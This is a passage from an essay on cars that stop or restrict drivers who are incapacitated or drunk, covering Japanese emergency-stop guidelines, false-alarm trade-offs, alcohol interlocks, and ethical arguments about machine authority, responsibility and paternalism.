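Japan approached the problem through buses, where passengers can notice that the driver has collapsed. In March 2016 the transport ministry, MLIT, issued guidelines for systems that stop a vehicle when its driver falls ill, covering every type of motor vehicle except two-wheelers. MLIT's announcement, *世界初！「ドライバー異常時対応システム」のガイドラインを策定しました* (2016), describes three ways to trigger the stop: the vehicle can detect the problem itself, or the driver or a passenger can press a button.

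The ministry expected that automatic detection would sometimes be wrong and that some passengers would press the button as a prank. The vehicle therefore warns the driver for a set time before it slows, so that a driver who is well can cancel the braking. The vehicle also has to allow for following traffic and standing passengers when it brakes, and it alerts passengers so they can prepare. On a crowded bus, braking after a false alarm could injure passengers even though the driver was well.

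The passenger's button lets a human make the first judgement without the delay of a phone call. A passenger in the front seat can also shake the driver's shoulder, which neither a camera nor a remote assistant can do. But the button doesn't help someone who drives alone.

MLIT's *ドライバー異常時対応システムについて*, an overview of the programme, also describes three ways of stopping:

- The vehicle slows gradually to a halt without steering.
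- It keeps to its lane and stops there.
- It keeps to its lane while slowing, then moves to the shoulder or a similar place if possible, changing lanes if necessary.

The first option is cheap, but it is risky on any road that isn't straight. Even on a straight road, a coach that brakes gently from 60 km/h with its heading one degree off drifts about 1.2 m sideways before it stops. A coach 2.5 m wide has only half a metre to spare on each side of a 3.5 m lane, so it would end up partly outside the lane.

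MLIT published guidelines for moving to the shoulder on expressways in 2018 and on ordinary roads in 2019. The version for ordinary roads adds a function that avoids unsuitable stopping places, presumably including junctions and level crossings. Coaches with an emergency button for the driver and passengers went on sale in July 2018. When a manufacturer announced a city bus with a similar system the following year, MLIT's Chubu District Transport Bureau issued a notice, *ドライバー異常時対応システムを搭載した一般路線バスに係る留意事項の周知について* (2019), asking bus operators to explain the system to passengers, especially those who stand, because it depends on their cooperation.

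### Crashes avoided and wrong stops

Judging whether these systems work requires knowing how often they have activated and how often the driver was really unresponsive when they did. Nobody appears to publish those numbers. The available figures mostly describe the size of the problem.

According to MLIT, drivers' sudden incapacity causes 200 to 300 crashes a year in Japan. If that count is complete, even a perfect system could prevent no more than that. MLIT's *健康起因事故発生状況と健康起因事故防止のための取組について* (2022) covers bus, taxi and truck drivers who became too ill to continue. About three in ten of the cases reported in 2021 ended in a crash. In most of the others, the vehicle hit nothing, for example because the driver broke off the shift. Many ill drivers can therefore still stop the vehicle themselves, or at least press a button, so automatic detection matters most for the minority who can't.

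Wrong stops could easily outnumber the crashes. Japan has roughly 80 million motor vehicles, so if each stopped wrongly once in a hundred years, there would be 800,000 wrong stops a year. Most would presumably be harmless, and the true number should be far lower because a healthy driver can cancel the stop when warned. But a system that prevents at most 300 crashes has to be extremely reliable before it clearly does more good than harm.

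Euro NCAP checks for wrong activations by having testers drive each car on public roads and note warnings and interventions that don't fit the situation. It may withhold or withdraw points if drivers would find the problem serious. This would expose a car that gives its driver needless warnings every few minutes, but it could hardly reveal a wrong stop that happens once in a hundred years. Only records from large fleets could do that. News reports can't replace those records, because journalists are more likely to cover a rescued driver than a well driver whose car stopped for no reason.

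### Lane, shoulder or hospital

The three main actions require the car to be right about different things.

| Action | What the car must be right about | Harm if the driver is well | Harm if the driver is ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | He is not in control | Another vehicle may hit the car | The same, and help may be slow to reach him |
| Stop on the shoulder | He is not in control, and the route to the shoulder is clear | A short delay, some risk when rejoining traffic | Little, if help comes quickly |
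| Drive to a hospital | He needs hospital care, and driving there is better than waiting for an ambulance | A long detour against his will | Treatment may start too late, or at the wrong hospital |

A car doesn't need to diagnose the driver before stopping in its lane or pulling onto the shoulder, because it needs to stop whether the driver has fainted, fallen asleep or had a stroke. The shoulder is usually better than the lane, but the car has to change lanes to reach it, and misjudging a motorcycle in the next lane could kill someone. If the car's sensors can't detect traffic beside it well enough, stopping where it is may be better.

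Whether the car should drive to a hospital depends heavily on what is wrong with the driver. Suppose an ambulance can reach the car in 8 minutes, the crew needs 10 minutes at the scene, and the hospital is a 15-minute drive away. If the driver's heart has stopped, the ambulance crew can start treatment after 8 minutes. If the car drove him to the hospital instead, he would probably not survive the extra seven minutes. If he has had a stroke, he needs a scan and drugs that the hospital can give him. The ambulance would get him there after 33 minutes, so having the car drive him saves 18 minutes.

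A car that can't distinguish these conditions can't determine which choice is better. The choice also depends on ambulance availability, since driving would be faster in both cases if the nearest free ambulance were 40 minutes away. A dispatcher knows where the ambulances are and which hospitals can treat a stroke, and she may be able to get an answer from the driver. Since the car can stop first and contact her, there is rarely a good reason for it to choose a hospital on its own, except when it can't reach anyone.

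### What a drive to hospital would prove

The rules support the same division between stopping automatically and driving to hospital. The UN's definition ends with a safe stop, and neither the Indian standard nor Euro NCAP lists a hospital among the places where the vehicle may stop. Regulators and testers can therefore check an automatic emergency stop against a written description, but a drive to hospital would need a separate description.

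In February 2026, Rishi Vohra described how his Tesla drove him to hospital. His account is an anecdote, and even if every detail is correct, the car set off for the hospital only after he had regained consciousness. The drive resembles an ordinary trip to a destination that a conscious person has chosen. It doesn't show that the car recognised a medical emergency, compared hospitals or decided to go to one.

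At the time, Tesla also sold its driving software to private owners as a system that the driver must supervise. Somebody who fainted a few minutes earlier is in poor condition to do that. A driverless taxi needs no supervision from anyone inside. If a remote human assistant sends it to a hospital, that person, rather than the car, makes the medical decision.

Carmakers who advertise a drive to hospital should say who chooses the destination, whether the system works when nobody in the car is awake, and what it does if the occupant's heart stops on the way. If an announcement omits these details, the feature it describes may be little more than ordinary navigation to a hospital.

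### Alcohol before the car moves

Alcohol is different because the car may be able to detect it before the trip begins. With an ignition interlock, the driver blows into a mouthpiece, and a fuel cell turns any alcohol in the breath into a small electric current that grows with the amount of alcohol. A control unit converts the current into an alcohol reading and lets the starter work only if the reading is below a set limit.

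Most interlocks also require further breath samples during the trip, because a sober friend might have blown into the device at the start and because the body takes time to absorb alcohol. Someone who finishes two drinks and leaves immediately may pass the first test but be over the limit half an hour later. If the driver fails a later test or ignores it, the interlock records this and may sound the horn. It does not switch off the engine, because a car that lost power in traffic could cause a crash.

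NHTSA makes a similar distinction for the technology that Congress has asked it to require in new cars. In its February 2026 report, it writes that preventing or limiting movement is "likely" an effective countermeasure when the car detects alcohol before setting off. Countermeasures are harder once the car is moving, and stopping in the lane may have "significant unintended consequences". The agency describes interlocks as proven to work for people with a drink-driving conviction, but that doesn't show how well a sensor in every car would work.

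Preventing a parked car from starting creates no new danger on the road, because the car is already in a safe place. It can still do harm, for example by stranding a sober woman in an empty car park at night, but she has time to phone someone or take a second test. A sober driver whose car wrongly stops on a motorway has no time to do either.

Alcohol also has a legal limit. In Streetsblog's *Experts Urge Feds to Get Impaired Driving Tech Right* (2024), Jeff Michael of Johns Hopkins University says the threshold for acting on alcohol is clearly 0.08, but is less clear for fatigue, distraction and other impairments. He is right that lawmakers have settled how much alcohol is too much, but they haven't settled how certain a car must be that the driver has reached that level.

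*Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) takes a smaller step, requiring new cars to have a standard interface that makes it easier to fit an interlock later. The interface doesn't test anyone. A court or an employer can decide who needs an interlock, and the car makes no judgement about other drivers.

### Alcohol in a moving car

An emergency stop system is a poor tool against a drunk driver who is awake. It detects drivers who don't respond, and most drunk drivers can touch the wheel when a chime sounds. Under Euro NCAP's protocol, that response ends the intervention. To stop such a driver, the car would have to overrule a person who is actively trying to drive. But under the Indian standard, a driver can override steering assistance at any time by a deliberate action, so Silva and Iqbal's proposal to forbid drivers from regaining control would need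 a different rule.

Some methods of detecting impairment can't work before the car starts, since a driver's weaving shows only once the car is moving. NHTSA is studying a dashboard warning light for alcohol impairment. The light can't cause a collision by stopping the car, but it would depend on the judgement of a driver who has been drinking.

Euro NCAP rewards cars that respond to impairment from alcohol or drugs with something between a warning and a stop. When the car detects impairment, it makes its lane support more sensitive and triggers its collision warning or emergency braking at least 200 milliseconds earlier, in which time a car at 100 km/h travels nearly 6 m. The driver may not switch the systems back to normal by hand, but the car may do so if it detects that the impairment has gone. Euro NCAP allows this partly to correct false detections.

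Braking slightly earlier inconveniences a sober driver very little, so under the threshold rule the vehicle can do it on weak evidence. Brown and colleagues' alcohol detector raises too many false alarms to be used for deciding whom to stop, but it might be good enough for this. However, the drunk driver stays on the road. Euro NCAP also requires detection to work only at 50 km/h and above, and it allows the system up to the first ten minutes at such speeds to learn how the person drives. Someone who drives two miles home from a bar through a town might therefore arrive before the system has done anything.

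## Moral arguments for and against giving a machine this authority

A car that pulls over when its driver stops responding already has some authority over its driver. Whether it should have that authority, or more, depends partly on arguments that philosophers first developed for other machines, such as weapons and care robots.

### Understanding what is at stake

One objection is that a machine does not understand what it judges. It can be set out in three steps:

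1. Judging what a person's condition calls for requires understanding what injury, death or humiliation means to someone.
2. A computer has no such understanding.
3. So a computer cannot make that judgement, and nobody should give it authority to act as if it could.

Evans and colleagues argue that a computer processes symbols whose meaning comes from programmers and users, so a picture labelled "cat" teaches it nothing about what a cat is. They think a computer is even less able to understand values, and that dignity cannot be computed at all. A car could store a numerical penalty for needlessly stopping a driver in front of his colleagues without understanding embarrassment.

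But they don't think this rules out letting machines act. What machines do matters ethically to people, so designers have to build in limits on harm. A car can pull over for an unconscious driver without understanding death, much as a smoke alarm works without understanding fire. The objection is a good reason to have people choose the limits, but not to switch off the car's emergency stop.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) raise a more practical objection in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. They define an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons about moral questions without human input at the time. They think supporters of such robots have to show that anyone needs one, and have failed to. Their main example is Corti, software that listens to emergency calls and flags callers who may be having a heart attack. It works on matters of life and death, but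 the human operator still decides, so nobody has given the software a moral role. They add that when a machine is dangerous, engineers normally fit a guard or a sensor, or restrict where people may use it.

*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) contains separate replies from eight machine ethicists and commentators. In one, Fabio Fossa points out that Corti only supports a human emergency operator. If an emergency service automated the operator's whole job, it would also hand over the moral judgement that people exercise in doing it. In the first seconds after a driver collapses, the car has no operator to support, so the comparison with Corti fails. The comparison works much better once the car has stopped and a dispatcher is deciding whether to send an ambulance.

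Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would probably call an emergency stop a safety feature, like the sensor that keeps a lift door from closing on someone. That is reasonable, but a lift door that reopens needlessly wastes a few seconds, whereas a car that stops needlessly in a live lane endangers the people behind it. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2014) argues that any activity that transfers risk from one person to another involves ethics. Someone still has to decide how much risk an emergency stop may transfer.

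### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

The philosopher James Moor's 2006 distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents helps to show how little understanding an emergency stop needs. An implicit ethical agent is a machine whose design makes it behave acceptably, or at least keeps it from behaving badly. An explicit ethical agent has ethical considerations represented in its program and uses them to choose what to do. Alejandro Rosas, another contributor to Poulsen and colleagues, compares the implicit kind to a cash machine. Its programmers use a principle of honesty to write rules of the form "if these are the facts, do this", and the machine only follows the rules.

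An emergency stop is an implicit ethical agent in this sense. Silva and Iqbal's crash formula, which scores people to select whom to hit, is much closer to an explicit one. Some designs would be hard to classify, such as a car that raised its own intervention threshold in a live lane because stopping there is more dangerous. It would be comparing harms during the trip, but with numbers that engineers had chosen.

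Poulsen would combine the two kinds and give the fixed safety rule priority. He imagines an automated wheelchair that lets its user steer freely, because independence matters to her, but takes over when she is about to hit something. A car designed this way might use what it knows about its driver to choose a gentler chime, but no calculation about his feelings could cancel the stop. Alan Winfield is more cautious. He wrote that explicit ethical agents existed only as laboratory prototypes, and that the public should be consulted before anyone put one to practical use.

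### Who would answer for a wrong choice

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns may do things that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted, so it may harm someone without anybody being fairly responsible. Matthias called this a responsibility gap.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007 and added the moral premise that killing in war is permissible only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths. He argued that neither the programmer, the commanding officer nor the machine itself could justly be held responsible, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

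In the case of the slumped driver, a neural network might mistake a healthy man for an unconscious one and stop his car in front of a lorry. Its engineers couldn't have predicted that it would misread his face, and punishing the car would be pointless.

Sven Nyholm replied in 2018 that automated cars work with people who set their goals, supervise them and can change how they behave, and that responsibility belongs to those people. A carmaker that monitors its fleet and sends out software updates is much like a manager. The German government's expert commission reached a similar view. Rule 10 of its 2017 report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*, moves accountability from the motorist to manufacturers, operators and the public bodies that make the relevant policy and legal decisions.

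The engineers also know more than Matthias assumes. They can't predict which drivers the network will misread, but they can measure how many. It seems fair to hold them responsible for selling a car with that error rate, even if nobody deserves blame for an individual mistake. The commission accepts that this means nobody is to blame for some harms. It compares automated systems to an airbag that inflates improperly and kills someone. The death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer isn't liable if it took every reasonable step to minimise the risk.

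Refusing to let the car act would not close the responsibility gap either, because usually nobody is to blame when a driver faints without warning and runs over a cyclist. Sparrow's premise also fits weapons, which are meant to kill people, better than emergency stops, which are meant to keep them alive. The gap is a stronger objection to a car that selects a hospital by a learned process its makers can't reconstruct, since a dispatcher could have made that choice and explained it afterwards.

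### Fitting the judgement to the case

The German commission's objection concerns dilemmas, in which a vehicle has to choose between two evils. The right choice depends on the actual situation, including how the people in it behave, but a programmer has to decide in general terms before the situation arises. The commission therefore concludes in rule 8 that automated systems can't be standardised so that they "replace or anticipate the decision of a responsible driver".

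The rule also gives a legal reason. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but isn't necessarily culpable. A court decides that afterwards, based on the circumstances, and its judgement can't easily be turned into instructions for cars.

The commission imagines a man driving on a hillside when children appear in the road ahead. He can go over the cliff or risk killing them. He decides whether to accept his own death, but if a program were driving, a stranger would have made that decision for him. The commission finds this troubling even when the stranger's decision is correct.

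The slumped driver isn't in that position, because he can't decide anything. If the program weren't allowed to decide, nobody would. The commission is also willing to make general rules when judging each case isn't feasible. Rule 7 requires vehicles to accept damage to property if this prevents injury to people. The commission admits that this could go badly if the property is an oil tanker or part of a city's power supply, but adopts the rule because it should work in most cases with the technology available. A rule that stops the car when its driver is unresponsive has the same justification.

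Under Rule 9, "any distinction based on personal features", including age, gender, and physical or mental constitution, is "strictly prohibited" when a crash can't be avoided. This excludes Silva and Iqbal's age scores. It would also forbid a car from protecting its unconscious driver less than other people on the grounds that he might be dying anyway. The car could still detect that he is ill in order to help him, since the rule is about who gets hurt in a crash.

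Under the same rule, programming a vehicle to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission compares this to vaccination. Before anyone knows who will be harmed, everyone gains from a lower risk, as long as the programming lowers it equally for every road user. The members could not agree on what to do when several people are already in immediate danger and the vehicle can't save them all, and they suggested further study.

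Under Rule 19, by contrast, a vehicle in an emergency "must autonomously, i.e. without human assistance, enter into a 'safe condition'". The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving therefore refuses vehicles the authority to choose between people but requires them to make themselves safe. These positions are compatible, because a car can stop without ranking one person's life above another's. But it needs a definition of "safe" that accounts for the traffic behind it, and the commission left that definition to later international agreement.

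The commission was mainly concerned with vehicles that can do all the driving, at least on some roads, so applying rule 19 to an ordinary car whose driver faints extends the rule. The commission's explanation supports this extension, because it holds that the vehicle should, as an exception, keep control when there is no time to hand over to a human driver, and an unconscious driver cannot take over.

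### Speed and consistency

The simplest argument for machine authority is speed. Something has to be done within seconds, doing nothing has consequences too, and no human outside the car can decide that quickly, so the car has to.

Goodall doubts the claim, sometimes made by critics of machine ethics, that a human will always be available to take over. A driver who has fainted cannot take over, and Goodall's doubt extends to drivers who are well. American highway standards recommend giving a driver 200 to 400 metres to notice an unusual situation and react, which is 7 to 14 seconds at 100 km/h. When researchers put people in partly automated cars on an empty test track, a quarter of them read while the car drove itself.

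The best reply to the argument from speed is that engineers could make such decisions less common by restricting where machines operate, as van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend. A carmaker could, for instance, limit lane assist to roads with a hard shoulder, so that the car always had somewhere to stop. But a driver who fainted on any other road would then leave his lane within seconds. The argument from speed therefore still holds, but only for decisions that can't wait.

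Supporters of machine authority also argue that a program would treat people more fairly than a human would. They hold that people in the same situation should get the same treatment. A program applies the same rule every time, while human judgement varies with tiredness, mood and prejudice.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that consistency is good only if the rule is right, and that people disagree about which moral rules are right. Goodall gives an example of a rule that is consistently unfair. A car that minimised the cost of a crash would hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, because the helmet makes an expensive brain injury less likely. The car would penalise the careful rider every time, whereas a panicking human might hit either rider.

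Consistency makes a bad rule easier to find and correct. Suppose a thousand dispatchers are each slightly slower to help callers who sound drunk. The pattern might go unnoticed for years, and retraining everyone would take years more. If one program had the same fault, a tester could find it with a few hundred simulated calls, and the manufacturer could correct it everywhere with one update. This only helps if somebody runs the tests. The German commission wanted an independent public agency to collect and process the lessons from accidents. Without one, a consistent program may repeat its mistake in every car.

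### Whether people have already made the judgement

Some defenders of machine authority would say that the dispute rests on a mistake about who makes the value judgement. They would argue that everything the car does follows from a rule that people chose, knowing its effects, so those people made the judgement and the car only applies it.

Rosas's cash machine example supports this view. Goodall starts from the same fact but regards it as a major disadvantage. A human driver can decide how to crash based on what he sees, whereas an automated vehicle follows logic a programmer wrote months or years earlier.

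The claim is largely right for an ordinary emergency stop, because engineers chose both the warning time and the response in advance. It is weaker for software that learns, because people choose the training examples and the goal but may never have considered the resulting rule.

It is weaker still when the rule-makers didn't foresee the case. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe a couple who have been drinking at home. An argument turns violent, and the woman runs to her car, but its breath sensor detects alcohol and the engine won't start. If the engineers never thought of someone like her, they decided only that the car shouldn't start for anyone who had drunk too much, not that she should stay in the house. Nobody weighed the danger of her driving against the danger of her staying. The engineers may still be responsible, because they chose a rule without exceptions and could have guessed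 that some would be needed.

A car can't recognise that its rule needs an exception, but people can weigh an exception in advance once someone has described it. Suppose a car that blocks drunk drivers had an emergency override, and 500 ordinary drunk drivers misused it for every person who used it to escape an attack. Figures from NHTSA and the CDC imply roughly one death per 10,000 drunk-driving trips, so the 500 misuses would cause about 0.05 deaths. If only deaths counted, the override would be worth having if a person trapped without it had more than a 5% chance of being killed. A designer might dispute the 500, but she would then be making the usual comparison between wrongly allowing a trip and wrongly blocking one.

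An emergency stop could fail in the same way. Suppose a driver escaping a wildfire passes out from the smoke. His car can follow the road unaided, but its rule is to slow down, stop and call for help. The designers assumed that stopping is safer than driving on without a conscious driver, which is wrong here. A passenger would see at once that stopping is dangerous, but the car detects only that the driver's eyes are closed.

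Goodall mentions a milder example from the philosopher Patrick Lin, in which a fallen branch blocks the lane. A sensible person would cross the double yellow line to get round it, but a car programmed to obey the law would wait until someone cleared the branch. Programmers could add exceptions for branches, fires and floods, but they would never cover every case.

Designers could let a car override its rule to stop when the driver is unconscious if it calculates that driving on would be better. This might save an unconscious man from a fire, but it would also keep other cars moving with unconscious drivers whenever the calculation was wrong. Since such fires are very rare, the fixed rule seems the better choice, even though it would occasionally have a terrible result.

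### Whether a remote human supplies what is missing

A remote operator who knew about the fire could tell the car to keep going, if its design allowed her to. She would understand what was at stake, could respond to the particular case, and could answer for her decision. Adding a remote human might therefore appear to address all three objections.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a better test in 2018. They set two conditions for what they call meaningful human control, and neither requires a person to approve each action:

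- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

An emergency stop does fairly well on tracking. It acts when the driver doesn't respond and gives control back when he does, and both the driver and the designers would want it to respond to these facts. It fails at tracking in the wildfire case. It satisfies tracing if somebody at the manufacturer knew the error rates, understood what they meant and approved the system. In a large company, the work may be so divided that nobody did all three. A regulator could help by requiring a named person to sign off on the system.

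An emergency stop might be under meaningful human control even when nobody is watching. A remote assistant may provide less of that control, even though she puts a human in the loop. If she can't see whether a passenger is breathing, she can't take that into account, and if she has to follow a fixed rule, the decision traces back to whoever wrote the rule.

The assistant may still get the blame. Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the technology and the company behind it. In one of Elish's cases, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, much of the blame fell on the operators, although a light on their control panel had led them to believe that an open valve was closed.

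If a robotaxi passenger died while a remote assistant was trying to wake him, the company could truthfully say that a human had been in charge. Giving the assistant more discretion without better information or more time would expose her to more blame without giving her more control. A record of what she could see, what she could order the car to do and how long she had would protect her better. In Rule 16, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving already asks for records of how responsibility is divided between driver and system, especially at handovers. Extending those records to remote staff would be sensible.

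### Experiments on attitudes to machine decisions

Many people dislike the idea of machines making moral decisions, whatever the arguments. The best-known evidence is *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018), which reports nine studies of people recruited online in the United States and Canada. In the first six, participants read about a decision made by either a human or a machine, then rated how far they agreed that the decision-maker was appropriate, should make such decisions, or should be forbidden from making them. Bigman and Gray combined the answers into a score from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most permissible.

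| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death decisions while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Drone strike, successful and failed versions together | 3.53 | 1.90 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

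Each comparison used about 210 to 460 people, and every difference was statistically significant. Participants still preferred the doctor when the surgery succeeded, so the aversion isn't just a fear of bad results.

Bigman and Gray think part of the explanation is that people see machines as unable to think fully or to feel. Participants who saw less of a mind in the decision-maker tended to find its decision less acceptable. But when the researchers gave a medical computer an expressive voice and had it claim to have emotions, its score rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They suggest that a machine with feelings may also unsettle people.

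Other changes made more difference. Given three options for the surgery decision, 64 of 100 people chose a doctor advised by the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone and 4 chose the computer alone. When another group had to choose between a doctor and a computer that were both right 75% of the time, 7% picked the computer. When the computer was right 95% of the time and the doctor 75%, 72% picked the computer. But when each participant read about only one decision-maker, and so couldn't compare the two, a higher success rate didn't significantly raise the score of either the computer or the doctor.

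These studies have clear limits as evidence about cars. The participants read short stories for a small payment, and none was in any danger. More importantly, the driving study compared a computer with a human driver who could decide. Nobody asked participants whether a computer should take over from a driver who is unconscious. The surgery story comes closest, because the child's parents can't be reached, but a doctor is still available.

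Myers and Everett later extended this finding in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, which reports four studies with 2,604 participants on machines that only give moral advice. People expected such machines to be more utilitarian, meaning more inclined to favour the best total result, and they distrusted utilitarian advisers. They preferred human advisers even when the advice was identical, according to Shryock (2025) in *People are skeptical of AI's role in moral decision-making, study finds*. Limiting a machine to advice may therefore reduce the aversion without removing it. This may be a particular difficulty for carmakers, because setting an intervention threshold that accepts 50 false alarms to avoid one missed case is utilitarian reasoning.

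The aversion also seems to depend on the decision. In later experiments on nursing, people accepted a human nurse giving a patient medication by force, but not a machine. They accepted either one refusing orders that would violate a patient's autonomy. If this carries over to cars, drivers might object more to being taken to a hospital than to being stopped.

### Why aversion does not settle permission

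A survey shows what people think of a practice, not whether the practice is right. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish between acceptance and acceptability. People may accept being tracked by their phones, but that doesn't make the tracking acceptable. People may also reject something that would do them good. Bigman and Gray mention aversion to vaccines when they explain why even a misplaced aversion can affect policy.

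People's aversion to a computer deciding may also rest on comparing it with a conscious driver. Preferring a conscious driver to a computer doesn't mean preferring an unconscious one. People on the pavement also have an interest in whether the car stops, even if its driver would dislike the idea of a computer deciding.

The aversion still matters when designers choose the threshold and the action. If drivers hate being judged by a machine, each false alarm does more harm, which is a reason for a higher threshold or a milder first response. Drivers who distrust a system will also look for ways to switch it off, and a disabled emergency stop won't help anyone who faints at the wheel. Goodall similarly argues that people don't judge every risk by the number of deaths, and may refuse a technology that frightens them even if it would save lives overall. He is answering critics who say that the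 benefits of automated vehicles outweigh any ethical faults, which he considers perhaps the strongest argument against his field because delaying a safer technology leads to more deaths.

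## Overruling the person who is being protected

A driver's dislike of being judged by a machine matters less when his driving endangers other people. John Stuart Mill's harm principle holds that society may limit a person's liberty only to protect others from harm. *Saving lives in road traffic* (Nihlén Fahlquist, 2009) argues that even a strict follower of Mill can accept most road safety measures, because driving, unlike smoking in one's own detached house, exposes other people to substantial risks. A paternalistic rule needs a further argument, because the person it restricts can reply that the risk is his to take.

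### Who is in danger

| Person | Who is in danger | Can this person decide? | What the vehicle may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drunk driver | Everyone nearby, including him | Only partly | Prevent or limit his driving, even if he objects |
| Driver with chest pain who insists on continuing | Himself, and others if he faints | Probably | Limit his driving if a faint is likely enough, but not take him to hospital |
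| Passenger asleep in a robotaxi | Nobody | Yes, once awake | Wake her |
| Unconscious passenger | Himself | No | Call for help |

The two passengers look the same until someone tries to wake them, so the vehicle has to try that first. The driver with chest pain may also have passengers. Nihlén Fahlquist suggests that making a driver responsible for his passengers' seat belts follows from the harm principle, not paternalism. By the same reasoning, a car has more reason to restrict the driver with chest pain if his children are in the back.

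Under the threshold rule, this distinction can matter a lot. Suppose a needless stop does 1 unit of harm and leaving an unfit driver at the wheel does 50, of which 20 fall on other people and 30 on him. If all the harm counts, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. Someone who refuses to protect a driver from his own choices would count only the 20, so the threshold would be 1/21, or nearly 5%. If a conscious passenger refuses help, none of the harm falls on others, so on this view the threshold is 100% and no evidence of illness would justify overruling her. A sleeping passenger hasn't refused anything, so all the harm to her counts.

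### Interlocks in every car

A Swedish government once planned to require alcohol interlocks in all new cars, but its successor dropped the plan. *Responsibility, Paternalism and Alcohol Interlocks* (Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist, 2012) defends such a requirement against two objections.

The first objection is that interlocks displace drivers' responsibility for staying sober. Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist reply that giving responsibility to one party doesn't have to take it from another, just as making the police responsible for fighting crime doesn't make criminals less responsible for what they do. Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist also distinguish between blame for a past crash and the duty to prevent the next one. Car designers can take on that duty without relieving drivers of the duty or the blame. They accept that safety devices have made some pilots complacent, but those devices worked throughout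 the flight, while an interlock only tests the driver before she starts the engine.

This reply works for an interlock but is weaker for a driver monitoring system, which operates throughout the trip. A driver who knows that her car will stop if she falls asleep may be more willing to set off tired. Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist also doubt that people would mistake an interlock for a general test of fitness to drive, since it obviously measures only alcohol. People could more easily make that mistake about a camera sold as a detector of every kind of impairment.

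The second objection is that interlocks are paternalistic. Sweden's interlock commission said they were "mainly" meant to protect other road users, but it also counted the deaths and injuries of drunk drivers themselves when it added up the benefits. Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist think paternalism is a feature of the reasons for a policy, so a paternalistic reason doesn't spoil a policy that also has good ones. They consider three:

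- Protecting other people from drunk drivers is not paternalistic.
- Sparing society the cost of treating injured drunk drivers may or may not be. It depends on whether a society that chooses to treat everyone can count the bill as a harm done to it.
- Protecting drunk drivers from themselves is paternalistic, but often only in a soft form, which means overriding a choice that wasn't voluntary enough. Alcohol impairs the decision to drive, and by some estimates about half of the drivers killed after drinking are alcoholics.

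If half of the choices to drive drunk were involuntary, 15 of the driver's 30 units in the example above would count, and the threshold would be 1/36, or just under 3%.

Leaving out the harm to drivers who freely accepted the risk can change whether the policy is worth its price. The commission put the cost of interlocks at 14 billion kronor a year, about 3,000 per car. Crashes caused by drunk drivers cost about 1.5 billion in material terms and, by the commission's estimate, another 5.5 billion in human terms. Even if interlocks prevented all of these crashes, their cost would have to fall by half to break even. If half the harm fell on drivers who had freely accepted the risk and was left out, the cost would have to fall by three quarters. Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist concede that interlocks were too expensive at the time, and their argument relies on the technology getting cheaper.

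They also doubt that paternalistic reasons need to be excluded. If paternalism is objectionable because it reduces liberty, they argue, the natural response is to compare the liberty lost with the liberty gained. A breath test in one's own car is less intrusive than the same test at a police roadblock. Losing the freedom to drive drunk is minor compared with going to prison, which in Sweden meant at least a month for the more serious offence. A country that replaced much of its policing and punishment with interlocks might therefore give its people more liberty overall.

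### When the driver is sober

Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist don't discuss false alarms, which also restrict people's liberty. In the United States, the imaginary 99.9% detector would flag 227 million sober trips a year. If each false alarm delayed the driver by half an hour, drivers would lose about 113 million hours. If interlocks also made a million jail terms unnecessary, averaging five days each, they would save 120 million hours, which would nearly cancel out the delays. But if each false alarm stranded the driver for two hours, the loss would be almost four times the gain.

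The total also doesn't distinguish between liberty lost by people punished for driving drunk and liberty lost by people who did nothing wrong but set off a false alarm. Someone with an unusual medical condition might set one off every morning.

A supporter could add the years of life that interlocks would save. Drunk-driving crashes killed 12,429 Americans in 2023, and if each victim lost 40 years of life, the total is over 4 billion hours. This easily outweighs the false alarms, but counting it replaces the argument from liberty with the ordinary argument for saving lives.

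Allowing a second test is a better answer. Suppose a sober driver can repeat the test in five minutes and only 1% of false alarms recur. The retests would take about 19 million hours, and the 2.3 million drivers still stranded for two hours each would lose another 4.5 million. The total is about a fifth of the liberty gained, so the reply based on net liberty still holds. That reply is much weaker for a car that judges a driver by her steering, because she can only repeat that test by driving.

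### Consent and capacity in medicine

Doctors also have to decide when they may overrule a patient for his own good. In mainstream medical ethics, an adult with capacity may refuse treatment even if he will die without it. Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires that a person can understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate a choice. Doctors must assume that an adult has capacity unless there is evidence otherwise, and an unwise choice alone does not show that he lacks it.

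Doctors may give an unconscious patient treatment that cannot wait, unless they know that the patient has validly refused it. In 1979, Georgette Malette arrived unconscious at an Ontario hospital after a car crash, with a card in her purse saying that she was a Jehovah's Witness and refused blood transfusions. Her doctor gave her blood anyway to save her life. She recovered and sued him, and in 1990 an appeal court upheld an award of $20,000 against him.

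To follow the same rules, a vehicle would need to know:

- whether the person is conscious
- whether he understands what may be wrong and what could happen if he refuses help
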